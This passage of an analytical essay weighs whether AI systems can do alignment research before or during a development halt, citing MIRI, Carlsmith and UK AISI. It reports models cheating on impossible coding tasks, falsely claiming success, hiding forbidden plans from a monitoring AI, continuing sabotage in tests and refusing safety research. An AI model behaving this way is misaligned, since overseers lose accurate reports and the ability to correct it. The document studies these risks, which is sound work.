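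This is impressive, and few people would have expected it a few years ago. But Sonnet 5 was improving the result of one automated audit that covered the same ten faults, and Chen and colleagues warn that their finding does not extend to alignment overall. They did not test whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well an AI could supervise a far more capable one.

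### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. In February the figure was below 1 per cent. Google DeepMind reported something that sounds quite different in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

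Both reports could be right. If AIs did a fraction $f$ of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would go at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. For 26 per cent that is 1.35 times, and the real gain would be smaller because people had to supervise. The limit rises steeply, though. At 90 per cent it is tenfold, and Anthropic's figure went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

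DeepMind's own account has also shifted. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Anthropic used ratings by its own models to produce the 26 per cent. This matters because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Epoch had given six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2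 Astra 65. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

For an automated alignment programme, this preference is more worrying than the low scores, which will probably rise with the next models. The programme would use AIs to judge AI research because there would be far too much for people to read, and a judge that favours the kinds of mistakes it makes itself will keep approving them.

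### Whether a useful AI must be dangerous

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs will "do our alignment homework". They argue that an AI able to solve a deep problem on which the best human researchers are making little progress would have to be smart enough to be dangerous.

As a general claim about deep problems, this looks wrong after 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day, the company had a version of the proof that a computer could check, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, and the AIs that solved them could not defeat humanity.

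MIRI can argue more narrowly that the knowledge making an AI a good alignment researcher could also make it good at evading control. Unlike a mathematician, someone who studies how to stop an AI from deceiving people, hiding from tests or escaping has to think hard about how an AI would do those things. The models of 2026 were not harmless either, since some broke into other companies' systems.

Carlsmith expects any AI able to take control from humans to be able to do alignment research at the level of the top experts, partly because it would eventually need to align its own successors. For at least a while before they lost control, developers would then have AIs that could do this research. He doesn't say that this period would be long, and it might last only months if AIs were also speeding up the development of more capable AIs.

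AI systems that do research as well as the best experts might still fail to solve the problem. MIRI thinks the best experts cannot solve it, so on its premises thousands of tireless AI systems at their level would produce many unsound solutions. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen. In that case, he writes, humanity would have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or turn to enhanced human researchers, and the automated research would at least have helped to show that this was necessary.

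The book accepts that a fairly weak AI could help people understand what goes on inside other AIs. It argues, though, that learning to read part of an AI's mind is not a plan for aligning it, just as learning about the inside of atoms is not a plan for a reactor that won't melt down. That is fair, but nuclear engineers could not have designed a safe reactor without the physics, so the help would still be worth having.

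### Whether alignment is more like a proof or a judgement

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that there is no "ground truth" on which to train an AI to do alignment research, and no way to check whether an AI's alignment proposal is safe. Either both objections hold or neither does, because anyone who could reliably check proposals could train an AI on the results.

Mathematics is the best case for automation because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a hostile AI's proof is as good as anyone's. If solving alignment only required proving a theorem, the events of 2026 would be a strong reason to expect a solution soon. But a proof about a network is only as useful as the specification it shows the network meets, and nobody has written a specification for a safe superintelligence.

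Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research, including much of the work on making AI more capable, aims to raise a measurable score. Some is ordinary science, in which people check predictions, repeat experiments and verify the mathematics. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future. Humanity has a much poorer record with conceptual research. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary science and the conceptual part is the hard part to automate.

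| Part of the work | How people can check it | What AI had shown by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A computer verifies each step | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Fixing a known fault | Tests on unseen examples | Better results than experts' single attempts |
| Finding what matters in a set of results | Other researchers review and repeat the work | Below the standard Epoch AI expects of staff |
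| Deciding whether the next AI is safe | People weigh all the evidence | No reliable way to score it |

His plan is to automate the checkable parts first and use the results to make the rest easier to check. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments on how to detect deception or on how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. This answers much of the objection about ground truth. Wen and colleagues could score answers because they used a weak model in place of a human and kept the correct labels.

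The supplement's objection holds for the last row of the table. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, argue for it in detail in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, assuming for the sake of argument that the AIs are not plotting. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one.

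People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs' mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train AIs to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. An AI could eventually base a solution on arguments that no human can follow.

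Even if every piece of research were sound, combining it could go wrong, because papers can share a false assumption just as a consensus of experts can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI is safe, that all rely on the same unproven idea about how AIs work. Suppose that the next AI has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, and that each paper would fail to notice hostility 30 per cent of the time. If the ten papers were independent, ten clean results would reduce the chance of hostility to about six in a million. If the shared idea had a 10 per cent chance of being false, and its falsehood would make all ten papers miss the problem, the chance would be

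$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 1} \approx 9\%.$$

Computer science had an example of this in October 2026. Many results showing that particular problems are hard to compute had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve a certain logic puzzle. As Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and all those results lost that support at once, though nobody had made a mistake in any of them. Encouragingly, an AI found the error and a computer could confirm it. Alignment researchers would need an equally clear way to discover that a shared assumption was false before relying on it.

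Bowkis and colleagues discuss two approaches. Developers could train AIs on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate so that a person only has to judge the point that decides the argument. The first approach needs a theory of when skills carry over, and existing versions of the second have no good way to combine uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests for both. For example, one team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help, which would measure the errors that go undetected.

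They treat all this as research that people should do, while MIRI treats the same difficulties as reasons not to rely on the route. On the evidence so far, MIRI is right that nobody should accept an AI's overall verdict that a superintelligence is safe. Its case against using AIs for the work leading up to that verdict is weaker. If a fifth of alignment research consisted of judgements that people had to make themselves, AIs could still speed up the field as much as fivefold, cutting 40 years of work to eight.

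An AI's evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to trust than its judgment that a model is safe, because when the AI finds a way to make a model misbehave, others can check by repeating the attack.

### AIs that are not trying to help

MIRI's remaining objection is that early systems may have aims of their own. An AI that wanted power could hand in subtly flawed research, or do worse work than it could. Carlsmith takes this seriously and sees three ways to cope: the AIs might not develop such aims, people might detect or prevent them, or people might get good work out of hostile AIs anyway. He finds the last prospect quite scary, and it would depend on people being able to judge the research on its own merits.

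Tests for deliberate sabotage have been fairly reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage by four models placed in the role of coding assistants inside an AI lab, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise tests.

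Ordinary dishonesty is a more immediate problem. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August experiment, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that had to approve it. None of these eight attempts reached the top three in its group. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and depended largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may reveal less.

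Harder tasks seem to make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29 per cent. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, it may look impossible to an AI. An AI that reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it finish, as Mythos 5 did in the July 2026 incident, would be a bad judge of whether its successor was safe, even if it were not hostile.

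### Halting later, with better AIs

Some people who want a halt would stop development at the strongest AI that still seems safe, then use that AI to do the alignment research. Stronger AIs might do in a few years what would take weaker ones decades, so the halt could be shorter.

A rough model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that alignment would take people 40 years alone, that today's AIs would double their speed, and that the next generation would make them eight times as fast. Stopping now would mean a halt of 20 years, and stopping one generation later a halt of five. Suppose also that a halt has a 2 per cent chance each year of collapsing into a race that ends in disaster. Let $d$ be the chance that building the next generation is itself disastrous. Waiting is then the safer choice if

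$$(1-d) \times 0.98^{5} > 0.98^{20}, \quad\text{or}\quad d < 1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%.$$

If the yearly chance of collapse were only 0.2 per cent, the limit on $d$ would be 3 per cent. The model therefore gives a good reason to delay a halt to people who expect governments to abandon it quickly, but not to those who think it could be made very stable. The advantage also shrinks with each step. Going up another generation to cut five years to one would be worthwhile only if its chance of disaster were below about 8 per cent. The model leaves out the extra difficulty of enforcing a halt after more dangerous models exist, which is one of MIRI's main arguments for stopping early.

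It also assumes that AIs would help only with alignment. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AIs speed up the building of still better ones, and in the other, they improve people's ability to handle AIs safely. He wants people to direct as much AI labour as possible into safety. But research on making AIs more capable is easier to automate because its results are easier to test. Chen and colleagues worry about this too, because finding a fault that appears only over days of work takes far longer than running a quick benchmark. Like augmented humans, the AIs would make a halt harder to maintain if they sped up hidden capabilities research more than alignment.

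MacAskill has a different reason for not stopping at once. He expects a period when AIs do much of the research and make several years of progress in one year, and he thinks how people govern that period matters more than when it begins. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is good, because it might spread the change over a longer time, but says he goes back and forth. A critic in the same exchange replied that nobody is governing it. MacAskill's view makes sense only if someone will govern that period, and MIRI's proposed off switch would help with that whether he or the critic is right.

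In practice, MIRI's halt would be a version of this middle position, because the draft agreement lets people keep using existing models. A halt that began now would leave researchers with the AIs of late 2026. Most of the August experiment would also have been legal. Thirty minutes on one chip is about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and all 1,601 attempts total about $3 \times 10^{21}$, less than a third of the level at which a single training run needs approval. The technical body might still restrict some of the work, because a better way to train a strong model from weak supervision could also make AIs more capable. The two sides disagree much more about whether to build one or two more generations first than about whether to use existing AIs.

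### Narrow AI for biotechnology

MIRI does accept AI's help in one field that matters to its plan. The supplement to the book says that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed up the work of making humans smarter. MIRI thinks AI cannot be trusted to solve alignment, but biologists can test an AI's suggestions on cells or mice, where a failure would not cause a global catastrophe. An AI trained only on biological data also has less chance to learn how to manipulate people or write malicious software.

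The draft agreement allows for such systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes, took less than $10^{22}$ FLOP to train, so the company would not have had to report it. Biological models above the draft's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP would need one of its exceptions. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than that.

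Such AIs could help with several obstacles to raising human intelligence. They might identify which DNA variants actually affect the brain, design particles that carry editing tools into neurons, or work out what a laboratory-grown egg needs to develop normally. In the calendar of biological methods, editing adult brains becomes possible in 2040 and leads to a 28-year halt. If AI halved the 13 years of research before first use, the halt would last about 22 years. The same help would shorten the 53-year halt for embryo editing only to about 46 years, because the children would still have to grow up.

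An AI that designs particles to enter the brain could also help someone design a virus that does so. Governments would have to guard a biological model's weights and check who was using it, even if the model could never take over the world by itself. They would also have to decide how narrow an AI must be to be exempt from the halt, since a company that wanted to get around it would have an incentive to describe a general system as a medical one.
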